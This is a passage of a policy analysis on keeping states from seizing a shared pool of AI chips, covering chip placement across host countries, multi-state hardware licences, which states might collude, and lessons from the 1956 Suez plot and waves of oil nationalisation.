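Both systems must cope with losing some holders. A 5-of-7 key survives the loss of two shares but not three. Raising the threshold to six would make collusion harder, but the key could then survive only one loss. A pool of chips does not face quite the same trade-off, since its everyday work doesn't require a minimum number of hosts. If a fire destroyed one host's chips, the other hosts would have no more chips than before, so the placement would be just as safe against collusion.

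A peaceful withdrawal in which the host passes on its chips is more dangerous. If one of the 13 left and the other 12 shared its chips equally, any two could break out. The parties would need to start with 14 hosts to be able to lose one this way.

Another difference is that people can stop trusting a stolen key, while an ordinary AI chip works just as well for a thief as for its owner. If someone compromises the root key, IANA aims to publish a temporary replacement within 48 hours, and computers that have switched to it would reject signatures from the old key. A planned change is slower. IANA's *Trust Anchors and Rollovers* gives January 2025 for the introduction of the latest replacement and October 2026 for the switch to it.

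### Chips that need a licence from several states

The most literal way to apply a k-of-n scheme to chips would be to build chips that stop working unless several states keep approving their use. Each chip would have a small secure processor that stored the public keys of the signatory states, which it would use to check their signatures. The system would work as follows:

1. Each state keeps its own private signing key on its own territory.
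2. Before a chip's current licence runs out, the data centre asks for another one, which names the chip and its new expiry time.
3. States that are satisfied with the inspectors' reports sign the licence.
4. The secure processor checks the signatures. If at least k are valid, the chip can run until the new expiry time. Otherwise, it stops when the old licence ends.

Because the states sign separately, nobody has to assemble a master key in one building, and no state gets the position the United States has with the root key. The rule can be any access structure, such as seven of 13 states or two states from each of two blocs.

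A licence could restrict what the chips do as well as how long they run. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes a proposal called the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee (FlexHEG). Its secure processor could save snapshots of a chip's memory or control which other chips the chip connects to, and a protective enclosure could destroy the chip if it detected tampering. The paper also describes grouping chips, for example in sets of 128, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones outside. Such a group could answer users' questions but could not efficiently join a large training run. With both features, the states could issue ordinary licences for running existing models and require more signatures for training.

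An agreement in late 2026 could not count on such chips being ready. Scher and Thiergart estimated in November 2024 that engineers could probably design and test one version of FlexHEG in less than two years, and could then fit it to existing chips. They thought most of the verification methods they reviewed needed years of research. Nvidia already offered a feature that can limit a chip to approved code, but Scher and Thiergart doubted current chips would be secure enough against a determined state. The model treaty's drafters later gave an estimate that points to late 2027 at the earliest. An agreement signed before then would have to begin with inspectors and placement, and add licences as suitable hardware became available.

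### What licences would add to spreading

If licences worked, they would limit the response time, because other states would only have to stop signing them. If those states stopped as soon as they heard of a seizure, the chips would run for no longer than the time left on their licences. Without licences, other states have to act against the host, and a frightened government may put off that decision.

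The formula for B then uses the length of the licence in place of the response time, whenever the licence is shorter. For a training run that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today, and with sixfold yearly progress, the seizers would need this many chips:

| Longest time left on a licence | Now | After 1 year | After 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 165,000 | 27,500 | 4,600 |
| 1 day | 1,160,000 | 193,000 | 32,000 |
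| 1 hour | 27,800,000 | 4,630,000 | 772,000 |

With one-day licences, even all 13 hosts together could not finish the training run today without the signatures, because the pool has only a million chips. After a year of algorithmic progress, three hosts would have enough chips. With one-hour licences, it would still take 11 hosts after two years. Shorter licences can therefore offset some algorithmic progress, at least for training. They protect less well against copies of an existing model, which can do damage within the hour.

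Once the licences expired, a coalition without enough signatures could not use its chips, however many it held. In this respect, licensed chips are like shares of a secret. Better algorithms would not lower the number of signatures required. If every licence needed signatures from both of two blocs, they could safely hold a pool of more than 2B chips, which placement alone cannot achieve.

A patron that directed seven of the 13 signatories could still issue licences to itself under a 7-of-13 rule. The signatories need not be the hosts, however. They could include neutral states that have no data centres but are hard to pressure, and giving such a state a signing key is much easier than giving it 77,000 chips and the electricity to run them.

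Licences would also fail to restrict chips without the secure processor, such as hidden stocks or unconverted older models, so those chips would still count in full towards B. If the hardware's protection failed, the hosts would again hold ordinary chips. The safest design would therefore combine licences with the best placement the parties could manage if there were no licences.

The main drawback is that states could use refusal to sign as a weapon. Under a 7-of-13 rule, any seven states could switch off the whole pool, including chips that hospitals and businesses depended on. If the rule required two signatures from each bloc of three, two states in the same bloc would be enough. Very short licences make this worse, since a broken communications link could have the same effect as a refusal. Requiring more signatures (a higher k) protects better against seizure but lets a smaller group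 of states turn the chips off, so the parties would have to decide which risk they feared more.

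## Which states could act together

Planners need a list of feasible coalitions to decide where to place chips and which states should sign licences. To draw up this list, they have to work out how several hosts' chips could end up in one forbidden project. The hosts might be allies or take orders from the same patron. A foreign company might run their data centres, or a stronger state might threaten or invade them.

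### How a coalition could form

Allies have joint commands, shared intelligence and some practice at keeping secrets together. In October 2001, after the September 11 attacks, NATO sent surveillance aircraft to patrol American airspace under its mutual-defence clause. But allies do not always support each other. France and Germany refused to join the American invasion of Iraq in 2003. Treaties and joint exercises are evidence that a group could act together. Fast private links between the allies' data centres would be stronger evidence, since a shared training run would need them.

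A patron state can bring in hosts that would rather stay out. Polish, Hungarian and Bulgarian troops joined the Soviet invasion of Czechoslovakia in August 1968, though Romania, also a Warsaw Pact member, refused to take part. Signs that a host has a patron include foreign garrisons, large debts, and reliance on one country for arms or energy. The best evidence is a record of obeying the patron even when doing so harmed the host.

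If one foreign company runs data centres in several countries, its home government may be able to give it orders, and the hosts might not know. Hosts may discover this control by checking the contracts and finding out who holds the administrator passwords and who supplies the software updates. Ownership records may mislead. For decades, the Swiss firm Crypto AG sold cipher machines to governments around the world while the CIA secretly owned it, at first jointly with West German intelligence.

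A coalition could gain a host's chips by invading it, without the host colluding. When Germany invaded Norway in 1940, it gained the Vemork plant, then the only large producer of heavy water, which German physicists wanted for reactor research. Norwegian saboteurs did not stop production until February 1943. The list of possible coalitions should therefore pair a weakly defended host with any strong neighbour, even if the two are enemies. Troop movements near the border and a data centre's dependence on the neighbour's electricity would be warning signs.

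A state can coerce a host without invading it. Iranian drones damaged three Amazon Web Services data centres in the Middle East in March 2026, according to Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026). An attacker can't train a model on chips it has destroyed, but fear of another strike might persuade a host to cooperate.

### The San Francisco Declaration

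The San Francisco Declaration on the Secure Foundations of Enduring Prosperity is the most recent evidence of how states align over AI. The United States signed it on 15 November 2026 with Australia, India, Israel, Japan, South Korea, Qatar, Singapore, the United Arab Emirates and the United Kingdom. The declaration is part of Pax Silica, an American-led initiative to protect AI supply chains.

The signatories of the San Francisco Declaration described themselves as "aligned partners" and called the protection of sensitive technologies and critical infrastructure "a shared endeavour", according to Times of Oman's *US, India and 8 other nations sign San Francisco Declaration* (2026). That infrastructure includes ports, energy networks and computing systems. The signatories also proposed five working groups, on innovation policy, AI adoption, supply chains, secure industrial hubs, and security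 and resilience.

The ten states that signed the declaration accepted few firm duties. It has no common list of controlled technologies and no binding limits on exports to China, as 凤凰网's *美国联合9国签署AI供应链安全宣言，欧盟准备跟进* (2026) pointed out. Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) noted that the governments also left open how they would carry out the declaration. An agreement to protect supply chains is weak evidence that these states would break a treaty together. Still, the working groups would bring their officials into regular contact, which would make secret planning easier.

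Australia, Japan, South Korea and the United Kingdom are long-standing treaty allies of the United States. The other five partners are not, so a planner who looked only at defence treaties would miss them.

### Measuring alignment and influence

Political scientists' data on alliances could help identify which states might act together. The Correlates of War project, an academic collection of data on conflict, sorts formal alliances into defence pacts, neutrality or non-aggression pacts, and ententes, whose members promise only to consult each other. The Alliance Treaty Obligations and Provisions project records the treaty terms in more detail, including whether members promised to join each other's attacks as well as defend each other. Neither project can include treaties that are still secret, and a written promise does not show whether a government would keep it.

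Votes in the UN General Assembly cover almost every state. One common score measures how similarly two states vote, from 1 if they always vote alike to −1 if they always vote on opposite sides. Two states that agree on 80 of 100 votes, with no abstentions, score 0.6. If the Assembly then holds 100 more votes on a question they disagree about, their score falls to −0.2, even though neither government has changed its position. Newer methods reduce this problem by using resolutions that come up year after year to set a common scale.

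But governments risk little when they vote, and most votes have nothing to do with AI. Gulf states that host American forces often vote against the United States on Israel and the Palestinians, so their voting records would make them look like unlikely American partners.

The Formal Bilateral Influence Capacity (FBIC) index comes closer to measuring what a patron can do. It uses 42 economic, political and security indicators, according to HCSS, a Dutch security think tank that helped develop it. These feed into two measures, defined in slides from the Pardee Center and Atlantic Council (2021). Bandwidth is the volume of activity between two states, and dependence is how much one state relies on the other for trade, aid and arms. If trade between two states makes up half of one state's trade and 2% of the other's, they have the same bandwidth, but the first is far more dependent. The index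 therefore scores each state's influence over the other separately.

A 2021 report from the University of Denver's Korbel School used the index to compare American and Chinese influence, with data on pairs of states from 1960 to 2020. RAND researchers called the index one of the best-developed indexes of influence, according to HCSS's *RAND study cites power and influence in a globalized world*.

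The index excludes illicit influence by design, so bribery, blackmail and a secretly owned company would not count. It also measures a state's capacity to influence another, not its willingness. A more important gap for a pool of chips is that a country's dependence on trade, aid and arms may be only weakly related to who runs its data centres.

None of these measures gives a yes or no answer. A planner could use them to list pairs of states that deserve a closer look, but would have to choose a cut-off for including a pair. It would be sensible to work out the placement of chips under several cut-offs, because if a small change in the cut-off moves many chips, the placement rests on very uncertain judgements.

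### Who operates the data centres

The best data on foreign operators come from *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2025), which covers 775 data centre projects outside the United States. The researchers looked for projects in 193 countries and found them in 123. For each country, they asked Perplexity, an AI search tool, a standard question, and ran ordinary searches where it found nothing clear. They then checked the original sources and recorded 26 details of each project, including its operator.

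The study counted a company as the operator if it ran the site or provided cloud services there, but not if it only supplied money or hardware. Few projects disclose how many chips they have, so the study used investment as a rough substitute for computing power. The projects, including some that were only planned, were worth $360 billion in total.

This table counts Chinese firms' projects inside China as domestic:

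| Operator | Share of projects | Share of investment | Share of investment in AI projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| American firm | 18% | 48% | 56% |
| Chinese firm outside China | 6% | 1% | 0% |
| Other foreign firm | 12% | 0% | 0% |
| Domestic firm | 12% | 15% | 19% |
| Unknown | 53% | 36% | 25% |

Foreign firms operated about 49% of the investment. Richardson and colleagues estimate 53%, but their figure includes Chinese firms working in China. The American share could be from 48% to 84%, depending on who runs the projects with no known operator.

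American firms accounted for all the investment with a known operator in 26 countries, and Chinese firms in eight. Even if a pool of compute were spread across those 26 countries, the US government might have some authority over the operators in all of them.

Richardson and colleagues estimate that the American government could claim legal authority over about 76% of the world's computing power. They add the 54% located in the United States to 48% of the 46% located elsewhere. But they point out that control also depends on enforcement and on whether the company cooperates.

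The sample also has weaknesses. The standard question was about "sovereign" computing projects, which may not be typical of data centres in general. Public information about Chinese projects is scarce, and the data end in the third quarter of 2024, before the largest Gulf deals.

### Who could direct a Gulf cluster

The Gulf deals divide control between the host state and American companies in different ways. *U.S. AI Statecraft* (Chavez, 2025) compares four of them. G42 is a leading AI company aligned with the UAE government, and Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund owns Humain.

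| Project | Who controls the site | Who runs the AI systems | Security terms in October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and G42, UAE | G42 | Microsoft | A binding agreement between the companies |
| Stargate UAE | G42 | American firms, as planned | A partnership between governments, details unsettled |
| AWS and Humain, Saudi Arabia | Not disclosed | AWS runs the cloud, Humain its own models | None announced |
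| Nvidia and Humain, Saudi Arabia | Humain | Humain | None announced |

The Microsoft agreement has the firmest terms. A joint committee is supposed to check compliance every quarter, and Microsoft can seek financial penalties through arbitration in London. These are reasonable remedies for a breach of contract, but a breakout lasting a week or a month would probably be over before arbitration began.

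The American government can also withdraw export licences, which would stop further deliveries. This is a serious threat to a country that wants new chips every year, but it would not switch off chips already installed. Chavez warns that a host's sovereignty over the physical sites may ultimately override American influence.

In an open dispute, the host would probably win control of the chips. Microsoft could lock its accounts and withdraw its engineers, but the UAE controls the buildings and the power supply, and Emirati engineers could try to wipe the machines and install other software. This work might take up much of a short response time. Humain would lose less time at the sites it runs itself, because its staff would already know the systems.

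The operator has the advantage when there is no open dispute. An American company acting on its government's orders could start a forbidden project remotely, and the host would have to notice the project before it could respond by cutting the power. A host that depended on American protection might choose not to.

A cautious planner should therefore count the same chips towards both governments' coalitions. Under a preliminary agreement that Chavez describes, up to 500,000 advanced Nvidia chips a year could go to the UAE, a fifth of them for G42 and the rest for American firms operating there. Suppose a Gulf state hosts 100,000 H100-equivalents, split in the same proportions. All 100,000 count towards any coalition that includes the host, and 80,000 also count towards any that includes the United States. If the United States had another 90,000 at home, it would have 170,000 in total, enough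 for a 10²⁶ FLOP training run in a week. The linear programme can handle this if the planner enters the two groups of chips separately.

The first phase of Stargate UAE alone should have about 100,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips. If each is equivalent to at least 1.65 H100s, which is well within its specifications, the site would reach the same breakout scale of 165,000 H100 equivalents.

Hosts also influence their patrons. Gulf money helps finance American AI companies, and Brookings warns that hosts could gain leverage over American decisions because moving data centres is expensive. An American government that depended on Gulf sites might hesitate to punish a seizure there, which would lengthen the response time and lower B.

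### A neutral state that depends on one power

Finland was officially neutral during the Cold War but had to take Soviet wishes into account. In 1961, after the Soviet Union demanded military consultations, the main challenger to Finland's president withdrew from the coming election. Yet Finland kept its democracy and traded with the West. The Soviet Union could limit Finland's choices without being able to dictate all of them.

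A patron whose companies already operated the chips in a neutral state could ask little of its host, perhaps only to leave the power on and delay the inspectors. That is much less than asking the host to seize a data centre and defy most of the world. A list of states that could act together should therefore include a neutral host alongside a patron that supplies both its security and its data centre operators. The case for including them is weaker if the host relies on one power for defence and on that power's rival for computing, since either could punish it for helping the other.

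### Allies who distrust each other

Greece and Turkey have both belonged to NATO since 1952. After Turkey invaded Cyprus in 1974, Greece withdrew from the alliance's military command for six years. The two would make poor partners in a secret AI project, although an alliance dataset records a defence pact between them.

Distrust has affected Pax Silica too. France, among its strongest critics in the EU, called it an attempt to "colonize Europe", according to a Euronews report cited in Tao's *EU joining Pax Silica comes at cost of AI independence* (2026). Euronews' *Trump's upgrade of US-led AI alliance runs into European resistance* (2026) reported that before the November declaration, EU countries objected to its vague definitions and the risk to their freedom to regulate.

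A planner could respond by listing smaller groups within an alliance. Suppose six allies host chips, and distrust would prevent more than three from planning a seizure together. The six can safely hold just under B chips in total if the planner lists them as one coalition, but just under 2B if the planner lists every group of three instead.

The larger allowance assumes that the other three would stay out even after the seizure became public, when secrecy no longer mattered. But they might join a project that seemed likely to succeed, particularly if they feared being left behind. It is safer to list the whole alliance unless some members would actively resist.

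### The United States and China together

The United States and China would be the draft agreement's chief enforcers, so other states might be very slow to stop a breakout by both. If stopping it took a year, the two countries could complete a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP in that time with only about 3,200 H100-equivalents.

The two governments could also run separate projects and agree not to punish each other. They would not pool their chips, but each would gain the longer response time, and either could easily hold 3,200 chips.

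Rival powers have cooperated before to preserve an advantage over everyone else. In the 1960s, the United States and the Soviet Union worked together on the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which let them keep their nuclear weapons while most other members gave up the right to acquire any. A joint AI breakout by the United States and China seems unlikely while they are in dispute over chip exports, but an agreement meant to last for decades can't rely on that dispute continuing.

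Placement could protect against this pair only if the two countries sent nearly all their chips abroad, to states able to resist them both, and they would be very unlikely to agree to that. A planner will probably have to leave the pair off the list used for placement and admit that the placement does not protect against it. Licences that also required signatures from other states would give some protection, provided that the two powers could not defeat the hardware or force those states to sign.

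### Cautious and permissive lists

These judgements can lead to very different placements. Suppose the United States, Japan, Singapore, the UAE, China and Brazil host a pool of 300,000 chips, and B is 165,000. A permissive list includes only coalitions supported by strong evidence. On that list, the United States and Japan count as a coalition because of their defence treaty, and the other four hosts are each treated as acting alone.

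A cautious list of coalitions also includes states with looser ties. One is the four hosts that signed the San Francisco Declaration. Another is China, Brazil and the UAE, which have all been members of the BRICS group of emerging economies since the UAE joined in 2024.

| | Best placement for the permissive list | Best placement for the cautious list |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 30,000 | 50,000 |
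| Japan | 30,000 | 50,000 |
| Singapore | 60,000 | 50,000 |
| UAE | 60,000 | 0 |
| China | 60,000 | 75,000 |
| Brazil | 60,000 | 75,000 |
| Largest coalition on the permissive list | 60,000 | 100,000 |
| Largest coalition on the cautious list | 180,000 | 150,000 |

The UAE's holding drops to zero because the country could join either side. The UAE could host almost 30,000 chips without making the pool unsafe, but every chip there would reduce the safety margin.

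If the looser ties are real, the permissive placement fails, because both of the larger coalitions have enough chips for a breakout. The cautious placement is safe either way, but under the cautious list these six hosts could safely share a pool of just under 330,000 chips at most, compared with just under 825,000 under the permissive one. The parties would have to disable the extra chips or find more independent hosts.

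There is a good case for leaning towards caution, because a successful breakout could be irreversible and unused chips are merely expensive. But a planner who lists every imaginable coalition will end up with all the hosts in one group, and then no pool larger than B is safe.

### When alignments change

States' alignments can change quickly, including over AI. Iran began 1979 as an American ally, and by November militants were holding American diplomats hostage in Tehran. Pax Silica had nine members when it started in December 2025, according to the Elcano Royal Institute's *Pax Silica*. In June 2026, five more countries were about to join, which would bring the total to 24, according to Tao.

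Moving chips takes much longer than forming an alliance. According to Brookings, securing power and a grid connection for a new site can take years in parts of the United States. If two hosts became allies, the pool might remain badly placed for several years.

The list should therefore include any coalition that could form before the parties could move or disable the chips. Disabling them is faster, but it still needs the host's cooperation. Hosts could agree in advance that certain events, such as signing a defence pact with each other, would require them to switch off some of their chips under inspection. They would be more likely to accept such a rule before anyone knew whom it would affect.

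### Naming the suspects

If the list were published, governments would learn which of them the drafters expected to cheat, and with whom. China's reaction to the San Francisco Declaration suggests how badly they might respond. Although the declaration does not name China, the Chinese foreign ministry said that states should not draw ideological lines in AI or form closed and exclusive circles, 凤凰网 reported. The state-run Science and Technology Daily's *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026) accused the signatories of politicising and blockading the supply chain.

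Friendly states can take offence too. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, since rescinded, restricted some countries' access to American chips more than others'. According to Chavez, allies complained that nobody had clearly explained why they faced restrictions. A list of likely colluders would give them an explanation, but they would probably dislike it.

The parties could instead apply the same rules to everyone, such as capping the combined holdings of any states joined by a defence pact and counting chips towards the operator's home state as well as the host. Such rules would be less insulting but would miss secret or informal ties.

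Another option is for each party to keep its own confidential list of states that might collude and reject any placement that conflicts with it. The United States and China could then each guard against the other's partners without having to accept the other's suspicions. But the final placement would have to satisfy both lists, which would shrink the largest safe pool. The placement might also reveal what is on the lists. If the UAE offered land, money and electricity but received no chips, its government could guess that it was on one.

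## Whether colluding states could trust one another

Even states that could act together may be too wary of each other to try. This is the main reason to think that raising the coalition threshold, k, makes a seizure less likely. The argument has three premises:

1. Each additional state makes a leak more likely.
2. Each state must trust the others to share whatever the chips produce.
3. Each state decides independently whether to join.

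If each host had a 5% chance of being willing to collude, the chance that two particular hosts were both willing would be 1 in 400, and for three it would be 1 in 8,000. Those odds mean little if the premises are false. A 1956 war plot is a good test of the first two premises, and the history of oil nationalisation is a test of the third.

### The plot at Sèvres

In July 1956, Egypt's president, Gamal Abdel Nasser, nationalised the company that ran the Suez Canal. Britain and France prepared to attack but had no good excuse. On 14 October, a French general suggested one to the British prime minister, Anthony Eden. Israel would invade Egypt, and Britain and France would then occupy the canal zone, claiming they had come to separate the two armies.

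*The Protocol of Sèvres, 1956* (Shlaim, 1997) describes how Britain, France and Israel planned a war against Egypt despite having little trust in one another. Israel's prime minister, David Ben-Gurion, feared that Britain would abandon Israel once the fighting started, or even turn against it. He wanted to settle the plan face to face, and the three governments negotiated from 22 to 24 October in a private villa at Sèvres, outside Paris. The British foreign secretary, Selwyn Lloyd, travelled there incognito and told the Israelis that they would have to fight alone for about 72 hours. Ben-Gurion refused, because Egyptian aircraft could bomb Israel's cities in that time.

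They settled on a gap of at most 36 hours. France promised to protect Israel in the meantime with two squadrons of aircraft and two warships. French leaders also agreed at Sèvres to help Israel build a nuclear reactor. Shlaim considers the reactor a bonus rather than a condition of Israel's participation, but partners in a chip seizure could also offer each other things unrelated to AI.

At Ben-Gurion's suggestion, officials typed up the plan in three copies, and a representative of each government signed. Eden had not expected anyone to write it down, and the next day he sent two officials back to Paris to have the copies destroyed. Eden destroyed the British copy, but the French left his officials in a locked room for hours and then refused, and Ben-Gurion was already flying home with his.

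Ben-Gurion saw the document as a guarantee against betrayal, while Eden wanted to burn it because it could expose him. In general, when conspirators distrust each other, evidence that each can use against the others helps hold them together but also makes a leak more damaging.

### How long the secret had to last

Rumours about the meeting were circulating in Paris within days. But the plotters needed to keep the secret for only about two weeks, because Israel attacked on 29 October, five days after the signing and 15 days after the French first approached Eden.

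Calhoun (2007), in *The Musketeer's Cloak*, argues that an operation of that size should have been impossible to hide from American intelligence. It still surprised President Eisenhower, especially Israel's role. In Calhoun's account, the three governments hid their preparations by letting the Americans see what they expected to see. American spy planes had found nearly three times as many French-made Mystère fighters in Israel as France had reported, but officials in Washington never seriously considered that Britain might be part of the plan.

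Proof took far longer to emerge. Eden told the House of Commons that he had "no foreknowledge" of the Israeli attack, according to The Irish Times' *Revisiting the lessons of the Suez crisis nearly six decades on*. Anthony Nutting, a former minister, was the first British insider to tell the story, in a book published in 1967. Israel's copy of the agreement became public only in 1996.

The first premise is therefore true but easy to overrate, because the length of the preparations matters as much as the number of states. Suppose each state has a 5% chance of leaking in any given week. Three states would then have a 74% chance of keeping the secret for two weeks, and six states would have a 54% chance. If three states needed a year to prepare, their chance would be about 1 in 3,000.

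Soldiers could seize a nearby data centre at short notice, but preparing the training software and connecting sites in different countries would take longer and involve more people. An agreement that kept hosts from building fast private links between their data centres would lengthen that preparation and give a plot more time to leak. Someone would still have to believe the leak and act on it, which nobody did before the Suez invasion in October 1956.

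### How the United States ended the operation

Britain and France began their own attack two days after Israel's. The United States opposed it and could put strong financial pressure on Britain, as Boughton (2001) explains in *Was Suez in 1956 the First Financial Crisis of the Twenty-First Century?* Speculators were selling pounds, and the Bank of England was spending its dollars to hold the exchange rate at $2.80. The Bank believed that markets would expect a devaluation if its reserves fell below $2 billion. Britain needed American support to borrow enough from the International Monetary Fund.

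The British cabinet agreed to a ceasefire on 6 November. The US Treasury secretary, George Humphrey, still withheld help until Britain agreed on 3 December to withdraw its troops. That day, he proposed that Britain draw $561 million at once and arrange access to another $739 million. British and French forces left in December and Israeli forces left the Sinai in March 1957, according to Origins' *The Suez Crisis (1956)*.

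The Americans did not have to coerce all three partners equally, because once Britain gave way, the operation was over for France too. A larger coalition offers more such weak points, which is a better argument for a high k than the risk of leaks. But the pressure has to work in time, and it took eight days from the Israeli attack to get Britain to accept a ceasefire. In the pool of a million chips with 13 equal hosts, three colluding hosts would finish a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP in about five days. Even if one of them gave in after a day and a half, the other two could finish within the week.

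The United States was also outside the plot and stronger than any of its members. If it had joined the plot, it is hard to see who could have applied similar pressure.

### Sharing a trained model

A trained AI model is easier to share than the spoils at Suez were, because every partner can have a complete copy, whereas two countries cannot both annex the same land. Even a model with 200 billion parameters takes less than an hour to send over a one-gigabit-per-second connection.

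The first state to hold the finished model may refuse to share it with its partners. At Sèvres, France and Israel needed British bombers, so neither threatened to go ahead without Britain. But a state with the finished model on its own soil no longer needs its partners' chips for training. Partners who foresee this might never join.

Colluding states could reduce the risk of betrayal by leaving the chips where they are and training over long distances. With a method such as DiLoCo, every site receives the updated model at the end of each round, so if one partner leaves, all of them still have the latest version. Partners that trained at a single site could instead station engineers there to copy the model as it developed, much as French pilots in Israel gave Ben-Gurion some assurance in 1956.

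Neither method determines what the partners do with their copies. If each wants an advantage over the rest of the world, they lose little by sharing. Two rivals would each worry that the other would use the model against it, and each would gain less from a system the other also had. So the second premise is a real obstacle for rivals but a weak one for close allies.

### Rewarding the first to confess

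An agreement could try to make conspirators trust each other less. Competition authorities do this with price-fixing cartels by letting the first member to confess escape punishment. *Disincentivize Collusion in Verifiable Secret Sharing*, by Gong, Kate and colleagues, applies a similar idea to a split secret, where nothing physically stops enough holders to recover it from secretly combining their shares.

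Every holder earns a fee for keeping its share safe. Anyone who learns the secret early can report this to a referee, which may be a public computer program, and prove it by revealing a hard-to-guess fact about the secret. The first correct reporter gets a reward and everyone else pays a penalty. False reports also carry a penalty.

Once a group has colluded, each member wants to report before another member does. Only one can be first, so at least one member has no better than an even chance of winning. That member does better by staying honest if

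½ × (penalty + fee − reward) > value of the secret

Suppose the secret is worth 100, the fee is 5 and the reward is 20. The penalty must then exceed 215. With a penalty of 220, the slower colluder gains the secret (100), has an even chance of receiving the reward and fee (worth 12.5 on average) and an even chance of paying the penalty (costing 110 on average). That leaves 2.5, less than the fee of 5 for honesty.

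The scheme assumes that most holders care about such sums. Gong and colleagues call holders "malicious" if they may do anything, even at their own expense. The scheme tolerates up to k − 2 malicious holders, because any group that can recover the secret then includes at least two self-interested members, who compete to report first. With k − 1 malicious holders, a group may have only one self-interested member, who can help the others recover the secret, report first, and keep both the secret and the reward.

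Holders in a k-of-n scheme are interchangeable, so a report proves that some group colluded but not which one. Punishing all n holders would also punish the n − k who took no part. Gong and colleagues prove that no effective mechanism can rule out punishing the innocent in such a scheme.

### The seven-party example

Gong and colleagues' solution is to restrict which groups can recover the secret. Seven holders can form 35 different trios, but only seven are allowed: 1-2-3, 1-4-5, 1-6-7, 2-4-7, 2-5-6, 3-4-6 and 3-5-7. Any two holders appear together in exactly one of these trios. If holders 1 and 4 report, the third colluder should be holder 5, so the referee rewards the two reporters and penalises only holder 5.

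Further rules discourage a rush of late reports when several trios collude at once. Suppose everyone except holder 2 has colluded, and holders 1 and 4 report first:

- Holders 6 and 7 stay silent, because the last to report would pay the penalty.
- Holder 3 stays silent, because it completes no trio with the other reporters and would be penalised for joining in.
- Holder 5 pays the penalty whether it reports or not, so it should have refused to collude.

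To provide this protection, the seven-party version needs all its holders to be self-interested, whereas the simpler scheme would still deter collusion with one malicious holder when k is three. The seven-party version also depends on the first two reports coming from the same colluding trio. If only holders 1 and 3 reported, the rule would identify holder 2, the one innocent party.

### Rewards and penalties for states

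A chip host that exposed a plot could be rewarded with money, a security guarantee or a larger share of the pool's computing time. To penalize collusion, each host could be required to deposit money abroad, which it would forfeit if it colluded. Other states could also impose sanctions.

The penalty would probably be too small. The formula requires it to be roughly twice what the colluders stand to gain, and a government that expects a breakout to give it lasting military superiority might not be deterred by any deposit. If the breakout succeeded, other states might also be unable to collect anything beyond the deposit. Some governments would go ahead whatever the penalty. Shlaim writes that the French were determined to go to war in 1956 at almost any price, and a government that determined behaves much like a malicious holder. If k were three, two such governments could defeat the scheme.

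Timing is another problem, because a report about chips is most useful before the seizure, while the holders of a split secret can prove collusion only after recovering the secret. Before a seizure, the evidence would be plans, messages and signed agreements, which a state could forge to frame a rival. A state could also lure a rival into a plot and then report it for the reward. After a seizure, framing is less of a worry than with a split secret, because inspectors can see whose soldiers entered which building.

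The mathematics also assumes that no outsider, such as a government, changes the holders' payoffs, but chip hosts have patrons that could cover their penalties or punish them for confessing.

States can also collude more than once. Gong and colleagues consider holders who deal with each other indefinitely and might collude every time without reporting. To prevent this, they add a second condition: the slower member must earn more from a race to report than from permanent silence. But under the first condition, that member earns less from the race than from honesty, and honesty earns less than permanent silence. No set of payments can satisfy both conditions, so the scheme offers no guarantee for relationships without a known end.

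A reward for proof of collusion might still help, because conspirators who avoid written evidence for fear of betrayal have to trust each other more. At Sèvres, the signed copies helped to reassure Ben-Gurion. If an outsider had been offering a large payment for proof of the plot, anyone with a copy would have been tempted to betray the other parties, and Eden might have refused to go on once he knew the copies existed.

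### Coalitions that nobody planned

A coalition could also form step by step, without the states planning a seizure together. One host might seize its chips, a second seize its own in self-defence, and a third follow because the agreement now seems to have failed. Some of them might then decide that they are safer working together. They would have had no joint plan to leak beforehand, and they could discuss terms openly.

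In the pool with 13 equal hosts, a single host would need 15 days for the 10²⁶ FLOP run, so a response within a week would stop it. If a second host joined after two days and a third after three, the run would finish 6.7 days after it began. The response might also be slower than planned, since two of the states that were supposed to help stop the first seizure would have joined it.

The followers might instead form a rival project against the first host. Most of the danger would remain, because any three of them together could also reach breakout scale.

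The third premise, that hosts decide independently, matters even more than it seems. Spreading the pool raises the number of hosts needed for a breakout, but it also adds hosts that might be willing. The table shows the chance that enough hosts are willing, assuming that every willing host joins in. In the middle column, each host has an independent 5% chance of being willing. In the last column, as in the earlier example of key holders, hosts are willing only in a crisis. A crisis has a 10% chance of happening, and if it does, each host has a 50% chance of being willing.

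| Equal hosts | Hosts needed | Independent decisions | Shared crisis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 7 | 2 | 4.4% | 9.4% |
| 13 | 3 | 2.5% | 9.9% |
| 19 | 4 | 1.3% | 10% |

Going from one host to 13 only halves the risk even if the hosts decide independently, and it doubles the risk if they react to the same crisis.

### Waves of oil nationalisation

Kobrin (1985), in *Diffusion as an Explanation of Oil Nationalization*, argues that governments that seized foreign oil companies learned from each other's experience. After Mexico nationalised its oil in 1938 and Iran did so in 1951, the companies shut both countries out of international markets, which discouraged other governments. Other governments then saw that these sanctions no longer worked when North African countries nationalised in 1971.

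Later data support this. Mahdavi (2014), in *Why do leaders nationalize the oil industry?*, studied 62 oil-producing countries from 1945 to 2005, counting a nationalisation when a state set up a majority state-owned national oil company. Countries were more likely to nationalise after others had done so, especially others in the same region. The effect was strongest after one year, and some of it was still measurable after four.

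But governments can act at the same time without copying each other. Guriev, Kolotilin and Sonin found in *Determinants of Expropriation in the Oil Sector* that nationalisation was more likely when oil prices were high and political institutions weak. A price rise increases the temptation for every producer at the same time. When the price jumped in 1974, Mahdavi's estimated probability of nationalisation rose in all 29 countries in the data that had not yet nationalised. It rose from about 9% to 34% in Gabon and from 35% to 62% in Qatar.

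Mahdavi found that earlier nationalisations had an effect even after accounting for the oil price, but warns that the method cannot firmly establish causes. Either explanation, the oil price or earlier nationalisations, undermines the assumption that host states would decide independently whether to seize chips. News of an AI breakthrough could raise the value of every host's chips on the same day, much as the oil shock did for oilfields, and the first seizure could then encourage the rest.

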